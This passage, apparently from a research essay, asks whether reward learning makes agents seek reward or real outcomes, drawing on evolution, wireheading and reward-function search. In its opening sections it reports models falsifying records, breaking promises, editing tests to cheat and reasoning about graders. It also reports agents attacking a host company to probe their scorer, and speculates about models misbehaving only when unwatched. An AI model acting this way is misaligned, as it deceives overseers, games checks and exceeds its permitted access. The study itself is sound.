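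Later safety training had mixed effects. In a task with an impossible coding problem, the share of samples with such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a task that tempts the model to falsify records, the share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had acquired better motives or stopped writing its reasoning down. In samples of real use, reviewers confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.01% of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

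Thinking about the grader doesn't prove that a model acts for its approval. In one task, o3 reasoned more and more about what might bring reward, while its rate of misconduct ended up close to where it began. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what a model believed about the grader and watched whether its behaviour changed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded one way of writing a loop in Python and users who preferred another. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If *R* is how often a copy writes loops in the first style, the measure is

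```
gap  =  R(grader prefers the style, users do not)  −  R(users prefer it, grader does not)
```

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preference. The documents had to describe the grader and users as having conflicting preferences, because a model given only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, although the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evaluations.

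They then applied it to four saved versions of o3 from the same stretch of training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training. Results for conflicts between users, leadership and an invented European law changed little, so the models were not simply becoming more responsive to documents. A model that only wanted its tests to pass would also have no reason to change its coding style, since either style passes. These results are therefore better evidence of an interest in the score than cheating on an impossible test is.

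In a further experiment, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then needed it to finish the task. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks, and 9% if they described a grader that rewarded honesty. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. In terms of odds, the difference in belief had this effect:

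```
late version     (0.87 / 0.13) ÷ (0.09 / 0.91)  ≈  68
early version    (0.40 / 0.60) ÷ (0.24 / 0.76)  ≈  2
```

The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finished tasks barely changed its conduct. It did keep its promise because of the documents that led it to believe the grader rewarded honesty.

This pattern fits the earlier calculation for an agent with many different tasks and a single wire, with the grader replacing the wire. A language model has also read about graders before it receives its first reward, the possibility that led Turner to withdraw part of his argument.

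Another check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the test files. On the loop style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the cheating gpt-oss-120b had learned something more general than how to edit them.

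Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. The evidence about growth during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. A small gap could mean that the model ignored the grader or that it failed to recall the documents. A model that follows the grader might pursue approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal, such as not being modified.

Other evidence comes from models' internal activity. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, shifting the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor detected signs that the model was aware of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Counts based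 on written reasoning can therefore miss some cases of this awareness.

### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal answers.

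The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. Many also had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that agents most often said they joined to learn about the scorer so they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared credentials and equipment.

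In the table's terms, these agents pursued what they thought would count as a pass, and no longer the task itself or merely the right answer. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that wanted only its own score would not have volunteered to do. They may have done this partly because they believed the scorer would already reject them, so they had little to lose. Helping the group may also have become a goal in its own right.

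METR judged the agents' motives largely from what the agents wrote in their reasoning. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week of the agents' activity. They left much of the analysis of more than a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents that were often unreliable. They could not run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it. Commenters on the LessWrong version of the report objected that the investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, and that OpenAI could redact the results. One added that the test had an unusually high share of impossible tasks, which are known to provoke cheating. The finding is therefore good evidence about what occupied these agents that week, but much weaker evidence about what they would pursue elsewhere.

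### Want, habit, misunderstanding or imitation

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes that reward has instilled. A model that consistently wants a high score should change its methods when it learns that something else will be scored, while a model acting from habit should keep doing what worked in training even when it no longer helps. The paper's example is a Claude model that makes its work look more successful than it is, readily agrees that the user dislikes this, and then does it again. A model that was trying to please the user, or even to fool a careless judge, would have stopped.

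Schoen replied that the experiments with invented documents show models adapting to what they believe the grader wants. The author had already accepted this and claimed only that everyday use brings out the reflexes more. The two positions are compatible. The late version of o3 changed its behavior when its beliefs about the grader changed, which a fixed habit cannot explain, but those experiments used coding tasks similar to those in its training. Kimi's small gap suggests that a model can learn to cheat thoroughly and still care little about graders in general.

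Misunderstood instructions explain some of the cheating on impossible tests, since a stricter prompt reduced it. They don't explain the broken promises, since in one published example the model described its own plan as "explicit deception" in its reasoning. Imitation of human writing is the most plausible source of the wider misconduct in Anthropic's study, and it may also be where models get the idea of a grader. But it doesn't explain why o3 sided with the grader more as its reinforcement learning went on. Reward is the best available explanation for that trend, though the evidence comes from only one training run.

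### Agents that keep learning

Most language models stop learning before the public uses them. If a released model cheats to pass a test, it receives no reward, and its tendency to cheat does not change. It cannot drift as the agent with the faulty wire did, but it can keep passing bad tests this way for as long as people use it.

If an agent kept learning while it worked, its values would depend on what its reward measured. Suppose a coding agent starts with all its value on working programs, has a learning rate of 0.2, and is rewarded when tests pass. Its first faked pass raises the weights on passing tests and on the score to 0.2 each, and a second raises them to 0.32, so the agent now expects 0.64 of a full reward from a fake. The agent in the workshop expected only 0.36 from the current after two shorts, because only one feature was gaining value. The coding agent still prefers an honest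 pass, which contains everything it values, but a fake may take far less work. If the reward came instead from people who ran the program for a month and noticed when it failed, a faked pass would soon lose its appeal.

Something similar already happens between one model and the next. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that developers turn the misconduct they catch into new evaluations and then use these to improve their models. If a model misbehaved only when it correctly judged that nobody was watching, developers would have no misconduct to turn into an evaluation. This process could therefore favour such models, even though no single model learns after its release.

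## Whether evolution taught people to care about real outcomes

The commenter who doubted that an agent could stay interested in the button gave people as one example of minds that do seem to care about real events. A mathematician would probably refuse a pill that only gave the feeling of having proved the Riemann hypothesis, and many people who have never tried cocaine turn it down. The commenter credits evolution with this preference for real outcomes, while Byrnes thinks ordinary reward learning can produce it.

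Neither refusal is clear evidence that people care about what really happens. Cocaine is illegal, expensive and bad for the heart, and a mathematician who wrongly believed they had proved a famous theorem would soon face embarrassing questions. To test whether people do care, we would have to offer them a perfect feeling with no other drawbacks.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose the experiences beforehand, and once inside, you don't know you are in the tank. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, and concluded that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside.

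Most people say they would refuse to connect to an experience machine. In a 2014 study by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 84% of participants would not connect. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 77% would stay out and 13% would enter.

But people may refuse the machine because they dislike giving up the life they have, real or not. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this status quo objection by reversing the choice. He asked 72 students to imagine they had been living in the machine by mistake and could now leave it. He told some nothing about their real lives, others that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really rich artists in Monaco. In a follow-up, he told participants only that real life would be unlike the life they knew.

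| What participants learned about real life | Share choosing to leave the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in prison | 13% |
| They are rich artists in Monaco | 50% |
| It is unlike the life they know | 41% |

Suppose some people choose reality whichever way the question runs, some keep whatever life they have, and the rest choose the machine. Weijers's refusers include the first two groups, while only the first group would leave the machine when they know nothing about the life outside. That gives a rough estimate:

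```
reality either way        54%
keep the present life     84% − 54%  =  30%
machine either way        16%
```

With the follow-up's 41%, the figures for the first two groups become 41% and 43%. These are only illustrative because the samples and questions differed, and some participants may have left the machine out of curiosity. Still, many people seem to choose reality even when staying in the machine is the status quo, though few would do so if it meant returning to prison. Weijers also asked about a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with most of his enjoyable experiences in the machine, and 55% of participants favoured the machine for him.

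People's answers also depend on how the experiences are delivered. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of participants would connect to the experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. Someone who takes a pill can still move around in the world, so some of the resistance to the machine may come from not wanting to be confined to a tank.

One of Byrnes's commenters thinks it plausible that people would want to wirehead after enough reflection. The commenter declines for now because there may be good reasons against it, and because waiting for more resources and security would make the eventual experience better and longer. Someone could refuse out of this kind of caution without caring whether an experience is real.

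### People and rats who have tried it

The surveys asked people who had never used such a machine, but some rats have used a crude version. According to The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies*, the psychologist James Olds put electrodes into rats' brains in 1953 and let the rats switch on the current with a lever. He and Peter Milner reported a rate of 1,920 presses an hour. In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats an hour a day to choose between a lever for food and a lever for stimulation, and some rats ate too little to survive.

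A few people have had similar devices. In 1972, Charles Moan and Robert Heath described a man who pressed his button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and pleaded for more when they took it away. (The experiment is now notorious because its aim was to change his sexual orientation.) In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode implanted in her brain to relieve chronic pain. At times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and hygiene, and she developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access, then demanded the device back.

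If evolution gave this woman a preference for reality over reward, that preference did not stop her from pursuing the reward once she had tried the current. Her requests for help fit Byrnes's view that a person's other drives keep competing with a drug. They are also some of the best evidence that people can object to a reward while pursuing it.

Most people who try a drug do not become dependent on it. In 1994, James Anthony and colleagues estimated from a large American survey that 17% of people who had tried cocaine had been dependent on it at some point, compared with 23% for heroin and 32% for tobacco. Competing rewards may be part of the reason. In 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between an addictive drug and the company of another rat, and the rats consistently chose company. The rats presumably did not choose company because it was more real, so a strong enough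 rival reward can make an animal refuse a drug in a way that looks like a preference for the real thing.

### An environment where any mistake kills

The commenter argues that many people prefer reality to reward even though they learn from reward. Learning from reward tends to lead to wireheading, so people who had learned their values only from their own rewards would want the reward. The preference for reality must therefore have come from a process outside the individual, most obviously evolution. On this view, people mostly carry out strategies learned through evolution, then strategies learned by their culture, and add only a little learning of their own.

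To support this, the commenter imagines an environment in which any mistake kills. An animal that walks off a cliff dies before it can lower the value it assigns to doing so, and one that never walks off has no error to learn from. Selection still works there, because if one animal in ten happens to avoid edges and the other nine fall before they breed, the whole next generation descends from animals that avoided edges.

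Real animals seem to inherit this kind of caution. In 1960, Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk built a "visual cliff", a sheet of strong glass with a patterned surface directly under one half and far below the other. Chicks less than a day old stayed off the deep side. The researchers also tested 36 babies aged 6 to 14 months. All 27 who moved off the central board crossed the shallow side at least once, and only three crossed the deep side.

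The commenter is right that some useful behaviour cannot come from an individual's own fatal mistakes. But this case has little to do with preferring reality to reward. The babies were avoiding the appearance of a drop, even though the glass over the deep side would have held them safely.

Byrnes answers that evolution partly works through reward learning. It gave people a fear of heights, which acts as a negative reward near the edge, and they learn flexible ways of staying back. In temporal-difference learning terms, evolution put a small punishment before the fall, where the learner survives to make the correction. Byrnes agrees that evolution also built mechanisms that bypass the main learning system, such as the vomiting reflex, since nobody learns when to vomit by trial and error.

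Babies may also learn more of their caution about heights than the visual cliff suggests. Kari Kretch and Karen Adolph (2013) found that one-year-olds who were experienced crawlers stopped at a dangerous drop, while those who had just begun to walk often stepped over the edge, where an experimenter caught them. Most falls in infancy are harmless, so a child gets many chances to learn before coming to a cliff.

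Animals can also learn about a deadly danger by watching others. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka (1989) showed laboratory-raised monkeys videos in which another monkey appeared frightened of an object. The viewers learned to fear toy snakes but not artificial flowers. Monkeys apparently evolved to learn a fear of snakes easily rather than to be born with it, and here too a toy was enough to trigger the fear.

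The commenter thinks that most human learning is imitation, as when children pick up language from their parents and peers. Byrnes agrees that people copy each other a great deal but thinks they do it because they want to. He points out in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that you are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone you admire does, and less likely if someone you despise does. On his account, culture influences people through their own reward learning, so it is not a separate source of care for the world.

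### Innate drives and learned wants

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes says evolution developed the brain's learning algorithms, network architecture and reward functions, among other things. Learning within a lifetime then builds human intelligence from scratch. The innate reward function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and includes various social drives. It doesn't need a term for reality, because learning attaches value to the recognizable events that come before reward, as it does with the press.

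Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom (2008) used a conjuring trick to make it seem to young children that a machine could copy objects perfectly. The children were less willing to accept a copy of an attachment object, such as a blanket they slept with, than a copy of an ordinary favourite toy, even though the copied blanket would have felt the same in their hands. Genes can't specify a particular blanket, so the children must have acquired that preference after birth, though evolution may well have supplied a readiness to form attachments.

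Byrnes applies his account to the mathematician. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is not itself an innate reward. He guesses that the appeal comes from two drives, one to satisfy curiosity or relieve confusion and the other to feel liked and admired. He then considers several offers:

| What the mathematician would get | What Byrnes expects | His explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A pill that leads to figuring out something important and enjoying the admiration of important people, but without a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Accepts | Both drives get what they want, probably through some other piece of mathematics |
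| A pill that gives a false memory of having found the proof | Refuses | Neither drive gets what it wants |
| A pill that gives an equally good, motivating feeling without the discovery or the admiration | Refuses | It sounds like cocaine |
| The real solution, told in secret, with full public credit | Some people accept | It brings admiration, though perhaps under false pretences |

The table's entries are predictions, since nobody has made these offers to mathematicians. The first prediction also leaves out the hardest case. Byrnes's mathematician accepts because the pill seems to offer a real discovery of another kind. If the pill instead produced a perfect hallucination of the discovery and the applause, it would be a small experience machine, and it might give both drives every input they respond to. Byrnes would then have to explain a refusal by how the offer seems beforehand, when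 the mathematician knows that the applause will be imaginary.

### Admiration under false pretences

The fourth offer leads Byrnes to his view of social rewards. He argues that some people would turn down the secret solution because, in social situations, the brain's innate rewards depend in a complicated way on what a person is thinking. Many people would find admiration unappealing if they thought they had gained it by cheating. Such a reward is not behaviorist, because two people can hear the same applause and receive different rewards.

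If a person's reward depends on what they think, the reward function can distinguish some real events from their imitations, which the button and its wire cannot do. An admirer's smile is less rewarding to someone who believes it is fake. But the distinction depends on the person's beliefs, so someone who is fooled still gets the full reward. This kind of reward resembles Hibbard's proposal to score what the agent infers rather than what it observes.

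Another commenter gave the harder example of a captured revolutionary who lets his torturers kill him rather than reveal a secret. The commenter suggested that evolution built part of human motivation to work like a utility function over states of the world. On this view, people learn the function partly through social pressure and reasoning, and it sometimes becomes fixed. Evolution could have made the brain's wiring and learning rules complicated enough to block the most harmful kinds of reward hacking.

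Byrnes considers this unnecessary. Keeping the secret brings pain, but it also brings social reward, which is a real reward. The prisoner does whatever seems most motivating on balance, which may or may not be to talk. Byrnes knows of no case in which evolution adjusted the brain's architecture or learning algorithms in detail to prevent reward hacking. He thinks evolution could have solved the problem in the ancestral environment by editing the reward function.

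The commenter then asked why people don't form groups and admire each other all day. Byrnes replied that friends do enjoy one another's company, but the drive has limits. Admiration counts for more when it comes from someone who feels important, meaning dealing with that person feels high-stakes. If Zoe will admire me whatever I do, I start to take her for granted and look for admiration elsewhere. People also compete to lead. When two friends would each rather discuss something different, only one of them can show regard for the other by giving way.

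These limits would make the social drive hard to exploit, but Byrnes says that nobody, including him, yet knows how this part of the human reward function works. His account explains the refusals more simply than the commenter's, since it needs no separate preference for reality, but it doesn't explain the workings of the social drive, where people seem to care most about what is genuine.

### Whether selection favours caring about the world

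In a separate forum exchange, two participants disagreed about how much people's values can tell us about trained agents. One argued that people learn from reward and care about many real things, so reward learning probably tends to produce care for real things. The other replied that evolution had selected people for caring about the world, and that this selection could have shaped how people learn from reward and added other mechanisms. If so, people might care about the world even if agents trained with reward usually cared only about reward.

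The critic put this in terms of probability. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

```
P(people care about the world | trained agents usually care about other things than reward)
───────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
P(people care about the world | trained agents usually care about reward)
```

The top line cannot exceed 1. If the bottom line is 0.8, the ratio is at most 1.25, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 56%. The critic therefore considered people very weak evidence.

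The other participant estimated the denominator at 0.2, so the ratio could be as high as 5, which would raise a probability of 50% to 83%. The two participants disagreed about whether selection would have overcome a general tendency of reward learning to produce reward seekers.

To support the low estimate, the participant imagined an ancestor who cared only about the rewarding feelings of eating bread, having sex, gaining power in the tribe and seeing a son born. This ancestor would usually have had to do these things to get the feelings, so they would not obviously have left fewer descendants. They might have masturbated instead of reproducing, but evolution has not stopped people from masturbating. Friends might have noticed that the ancestor was only using them, but they would have had little reason to detect this motive, since someone who enjoys seeing friends succeed has a reason to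 help them.

A third participant asked whether this ancestor would die to save their children. Selection can favour this sacrifice. Each child has a one-half chance of carrying a given gene of the parent's, so a parent who dies to save three children saves an average of 1.5 copies and loses one, if all four had similar prospects of reproducing. A person who wanted only future reward would gain nothing by dying. The first participant conceded that such an ancestor probably would not make the sacrifice, though they might have learned to find status or a child's safety rewarding. The participant counted this as perhaps one bit of evidence, a factor of two in the odds, that selection had favoured caring about reality.

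The example is stronger evidence against the view that people maximize reward than against Byrnes's account. On his account, the parent compares plans by how good they seem now. Years of reward may have taught the parent to value the child's safety so highly that the thought of the child surviving can outweigh the thought of dying, even though no reward will follow. Evolution would still be responsible for the sacrifice because it made children rewarding to their parents, but it would not have needed to give parents a separate preference for real outcomes.

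### What genes can point to

If evolution did give people a direct preference for reality, their genes had to build it, and Turner doubts that they could. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he compares the genome with a designer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree, but the designer can't write a program that finds it without knowing in advance where the network will store the concept or how it will encode it. A person's concept of death forms in much the same way, probably in a cortex that starts out random, so it has no fixed location that the genome could specify.

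Turner infers that genes cannot directly build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, family or cheating on a partner. He says the same of thoughts about manipulating one's own reward signals, and thoughts about reality as opposed to a simulation or a fictional world. The commenter's proposal seems to need a detector for one of those. Genes can connect a circuit to the senses, however, because the nerve cells that leave the eye are in predictable places, so Turner thinks they could build one that detects cute faces and triggers reward.

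Turner argues that a concept such as "person" need not form in roughly the same place relative to the brain's visual areas in everyone. People blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so a detector tied to the usual place would miss their concept of a person, even though they care about other people.

His critics suggest that genes could specify a concept less directly. Genes could carry the equivalent of a few pictures of trees, and the grown brain could search for the neuron that responded most to them. They could similarly describe death as something that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act. The description would only have to fit death better than it fits any other concept, so it could be imprecise. Another participant replied that children often have to learn that death is bad and that the dead have not just gone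 away, which would be odd if they were born with an aversion to the concept. People could also dislike death because it would prevent everything else they want.

Another suggestion was that genes could build a face detector, store the face a child sees most often and link it to reward. Turner accepted that this could work, but doubted that it would locate the child's learned concept of a family. Animals use similar shortcuts. Newly hatched geese follow the first suitable moving thing they see, and Konrad Lorenz got them to follow him. People may recognize siblings by growing up with them. Joseph Shepher reported in 1971 that among 2,769 marriages of people raised on Israeli kibbutzim, none were between people who had spent all of their first six years in the same children's group. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai later interviewed people raised this way and found that many had felt some attraction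 to others in their group, so the aversion may be weaker than the marriages suggest. These shortcuts pick out the right individuals only when the young are raised normally.

A reviewer of Turner's essay proposed a more general way for genes to become linked to learned concepts. Older control circuits evolved before the cortex, and the cortex partly learns to predict what those circuits will do to the body. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon triggers the older fear response, so the learned concept becomes connected to the innate circuit without genes having to specify where the concept is in the brain. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. He had put the chance that the genome accesses several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and later lowered it to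 3%.

Byrnes also needs something like the reviewer's route, because his social rewards depend on thoughts, and a genome with no access to thoughts could not build such rewards. Evolution could supply an innate reaction, and the brain could learn which thoughts predict it. The brain might then learn to react to the thought of a real admirer but not to the thought of a fake one.

*The heritability of human values* (2022) criticizes Turner's wider theory of values using behaviour genetics, which compares relatives to estimate how much genes contribute to differences between people. If values are heritable, genes must influence them, but they could do so by making one person's innate drives stronger than another's. A comment on *The heritability of human values* estimates that describing the brain's innate reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything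 an adult likes and wants might take millions or billions. People have only about 25,000 genes, but roughly 100 trillion connections between brain cells. On those figures, most of the detail in what people want must come from learning, even if heredity shifts the outcome.

### Beetles and beer bottles

Many animals are easily satisfied by imitations, which suggests that evolution is not good at making animals care about real outcomes. In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia that tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The brown, dimpled glass resembled a female's wing covers, greatly enlarged. When the researchers set out four bottles, two attracted beetles within half an hour, and the six males that landed stayed until someone removed them. Elsewhere, another male kept trying to mate with a bottle while ants bit him.

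Biologists call an object a supernormal stimulus if it provokes a stronger response than the real thing. Nikolaas Tinbergen and his colleagues found several, including one for herring gull chicks, which beg by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. The real thing is a feeding parent for a chick and a female for a male beetle, but selection produced animals that respond to the image.

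We cannot explain to a beetle that the bottle is not a female and then offer it the choice again, so we cannot know whether it has a mistaken belief or an unwanted value. If it has no concept of a female apart from the features it responds to, which is possible, neither description fits. A person who mistakes a doll for an abandoned baby, by contrast, stops worrying on learning that it is a doll. But knowledge does not cancel every response to an image, since pornography can arouse people who know they are looking at a screen.

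Evolution can make a response more selective when imitations are common and harmful for long enough. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and some host species have evolved to recognize and throw out eggs that don't match their own. Hosts that accepted a foreign egg raised fewer young, so selection favoured finer discrimination. This corresponds to training an agent with recordings that earn no reward. The defence is incomplete, since reed warblers work hard to feed a cuckoo chick whose rapid calls sound like a whole brood of their own. Beer bottles have not existed long enough for selection to have much effect on how beetles respond to them.

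The same limit applies to people. Selection could not have favoured people who refused convincing simulations or direct brain stimulation, because neither existed in the ancestral environment. If people nevertheless refuse them, they are probably applying a more general tendency, such as Byrnes's learned wants or an evolved wariness of being deceived. The commenter's view is most defensible if it means that evolution prepared people to detect cheats, and that this also happens to make them suspicious of a machine that simulates experience.

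Contraception is a different kind of failure, because the people who use it have not mistaken anything for a child. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but the United Nations estimated that 874 million women were using modern contraception in 2021. They and their partners understand how reproduction works and deliberately prevent it, while still wanting sex, closeness and each other's company. Those are real events, and for most of human history they usually came before children. So even when people care about something real, it is often not the outcome evolution selected them for.

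## Whether learning outside an artificial agent could supply the same care

The commenter suggested doing much of the learning outside the agent, so that the agent gets its care for reality from its makeup or from imitation. Designers could do this in four ways. They could run many agents and search for the reward function or learning rule that gives the best results. They could have the agent imitate people who already care about real things. They could find the concept of a press in the agent's world model and assign it a high value by hand. Or they could build a reward function that responds to what the agent is thinking.

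### Searching for a reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the first of these ideas a precise form. A fitness function *F* scores an agent's whole life, but the agent never learns from that score. It learns from a reward function *r*, and the search looks for the *r* whose agents do best on average over many environments *E*:

```
best r  =  the r with the highest average of F(life of an agent that learns from r in E)
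```

In one experiment, the agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed from one life to the next. Fitness rose by 1 for every step on which the agent was not hungry, and water added nothing. But a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and his co-authors tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps, and this one won:

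| State of the agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore gains 0.04 in reward by drinking, although drinking adds no fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst. If the penalty was too large, the agents avoided thirst but ate too little.

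A second experiment searched 54,000 reward functions for agents that had to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life. The winning function gave the agents something like curiosity by making a half-open box less unpleasant than other hungry states, so they practised opening boxes while there was nothing to eat and were ready when food appeared.

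Singh and colleagues describe a division of labour that resembles Byrnes's account of evolution. The search for a reward function captures what is the same in every life, such as the fact that water helps, and the agent learns what differs, such as where the water is. But their agents could change their hunger reading only by eating, so a reward function that would have led an agent to tamper with that reading did no worse than any other.

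Trying every reward function soon becomes impractical. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) instead used a neural network as the reward function. They calculated how small changes in the rewards would affect the agent's learning, and so its total score over a lifetime, and adjusted the network to raise that score. In one task, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. The network learned to penalize the agent for choosing its preferred object starting a few episodes before each swap, which weakened the preference before the values changed.

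Zheng and colleagues also found that a learned reward function could work for kinds of agent other than the one it came from. It still worked when they reversed the meaning of the movement actions, added diagonal moves or switched to a different learning algorithm. Two methods that passed on a policy did badly when the actions changed, though one of them had learned faster than the reward method when nothing changed. They explain that a reward function records what to achieve, while a policy records how to achieve it. This is encouraging for the commenter's proposal, since designers would want an agent to keep caring about the press even if its body changed.

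Other researchers search for the learning rule itself. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh et al. found a rule in toy environments that also worked on Atari games. In *DiscoRL* (2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues scaled this up with a large population of agents that shared one network, which determined how each agent updated its policy and predictions. The resulting rule matched or beat the best hand-designed ones on several benchmarks, including games that had not been used to find it, and it improved as they added more varied environments. *GREMLIN* (2026) estimates that the Atari version of this search took roughly 34.2 billion steps of experience, and follows the same procedure with 32 smaller agents and 224.8 million steps. Small searches can be quick. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), a language model helped to produce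 and test 200 formulas for assigning reward in three hours, and the top formula raised returns by 12.5% over the best existing method.

These searches score a learning rule by how much reward its agents collect. If that reward arrived through a wire the agents could reach, agents with a better learning rule would get to the wire sooner. To favour agents that care about presses, designers have to score them on something other than their reward signal.

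### Selecting agents by real presses

Suppose the designers build the workshop in a simulator. The simulator keeps a variable for whether the button is down, so the designers can count true presses without a camera or a wire. Each agent leaves descendants in proportion to the number of true presses it makes over its lifetime. Half of the first generation want the press, and the other half want the current. Those that want the current short the wire as soon as they can reach it, and never press the button. When the wire is out of reach, both kinds press the button equally often.

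If the wire is within reach in a fraction *f* of lives, agents that want the current leave only (1 − *f*) times as many descendants as the others:

```
current-wanters per press-wanter after n generations  =  (1 − f)ⁿ
```

| Lives with the wire in reach | Share wanting the current after 10 generations | After 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 47% | 38% |
| 10% | 26% | 0.5% |
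| All | 0% | 0% |

Shorting the wire brings an agent reward when it learns from its own reward signal, but here it ends the agent's line because the agent gets no presses. An agent that spends its life watching recordings gets no presses either, so its line also ends.

But if no agent in the simulator can ever open the wall, selection cannot weed out the agents that want the current. Even rare access may not be enough. Suppose these agents work slightly harder than the others and earn 2% more presses when they cannot reach the wire, but leave no offspring when they can. If the wire is in reach in 1% of lives, their numbers relative to the others grow by a factor of 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01, each generation. Starting from half the population, they make up 62% of it after 50 generations. The designers would therefore have to include tempting wires often. They would also need many kinds, because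 an agent that learned to avoid this wall might still short a wire behind a floor panel.

The winning reward function also needs a way to deliver its reward. If it runs inside the agent and sends a signal to the learning algorithm, that creates a new signal the agent could tamper with. Selection protects this signal only if some agents in the simulator had the chance to tamper with it.

An agent that seized the button would still score higher on a count of presses than one that tidied the workshop. The designers could count only presses that the person made willingly, but then they would have to program a simulated person and decide which of its variables represented willingness.

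### Inheriting human concerns from text

A language model can take on human concerns without any search, because its first stage of training turns observations into behaviour. If a person wrote "a" at some point in a text, training makes the model more likely to output "a" there. People often write about wanting a real friend or a real discovery, so a model that continues their text will tend to write and act as though it wanted these things too.

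Byrnes thinks this explains much of the decency of today's language models. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he accepts a model's friendliness as some evidence that it isn't hiding indifference to people, but he denies that an agent trained almost entirely by reward would inherit anything in the same way. Such an agent learns to predict sights and sounds, but it acts by sending commands to its own motors. No simple rule converts a prediction that somebody else's arm will move into a command to move its own.

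His example is a man called Ahmed in a queue. An observer without social drives learns that queuing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds. This gives the observer a reason to join only if it already wants ice cream. Likewise, an agent could watch thousands of videos of people insisting on the real thing and learn only that people insist on it. It might use that to please them or to make better fakes.

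The commenter's route through imitation works only if the agent first gets its behaviour from human text and later reward training does not replace what it inherited. In 2025, Byrnes thought that language models got their abilities overwhelmingly from the first stage of training, and that callous behaviour was increasing from a low level as reward training contributed more. The experiments in which models first learned rules of conduct and then learned to cheat suggest that an inherited concern can remain in a model's reasoning but no longer control its actions.

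A commenter on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* was more hopeful, suggesting that the human-like character a language model displays might protect itself from the underlying training process, for instance by preparing training data that would keep the same character in charge. Byrnes replied that the character might itself be pretending. A story about a kind person and a story about a villain acting kindly could use exactly the same words until page 72. A model that imitated those words could have learned either character, so its care might be real or only an appearance.

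Even a faithful copy of human concerns would include human mistakes. Another commenter on the plan gave the example of bodybuilders who use synthol, an oil that makes a muscle look bigger without making it stronger. The commenter suspected that some of them had lost track of what they wanted, because the result hardly looks like muscle.

### Writing a value into the agent

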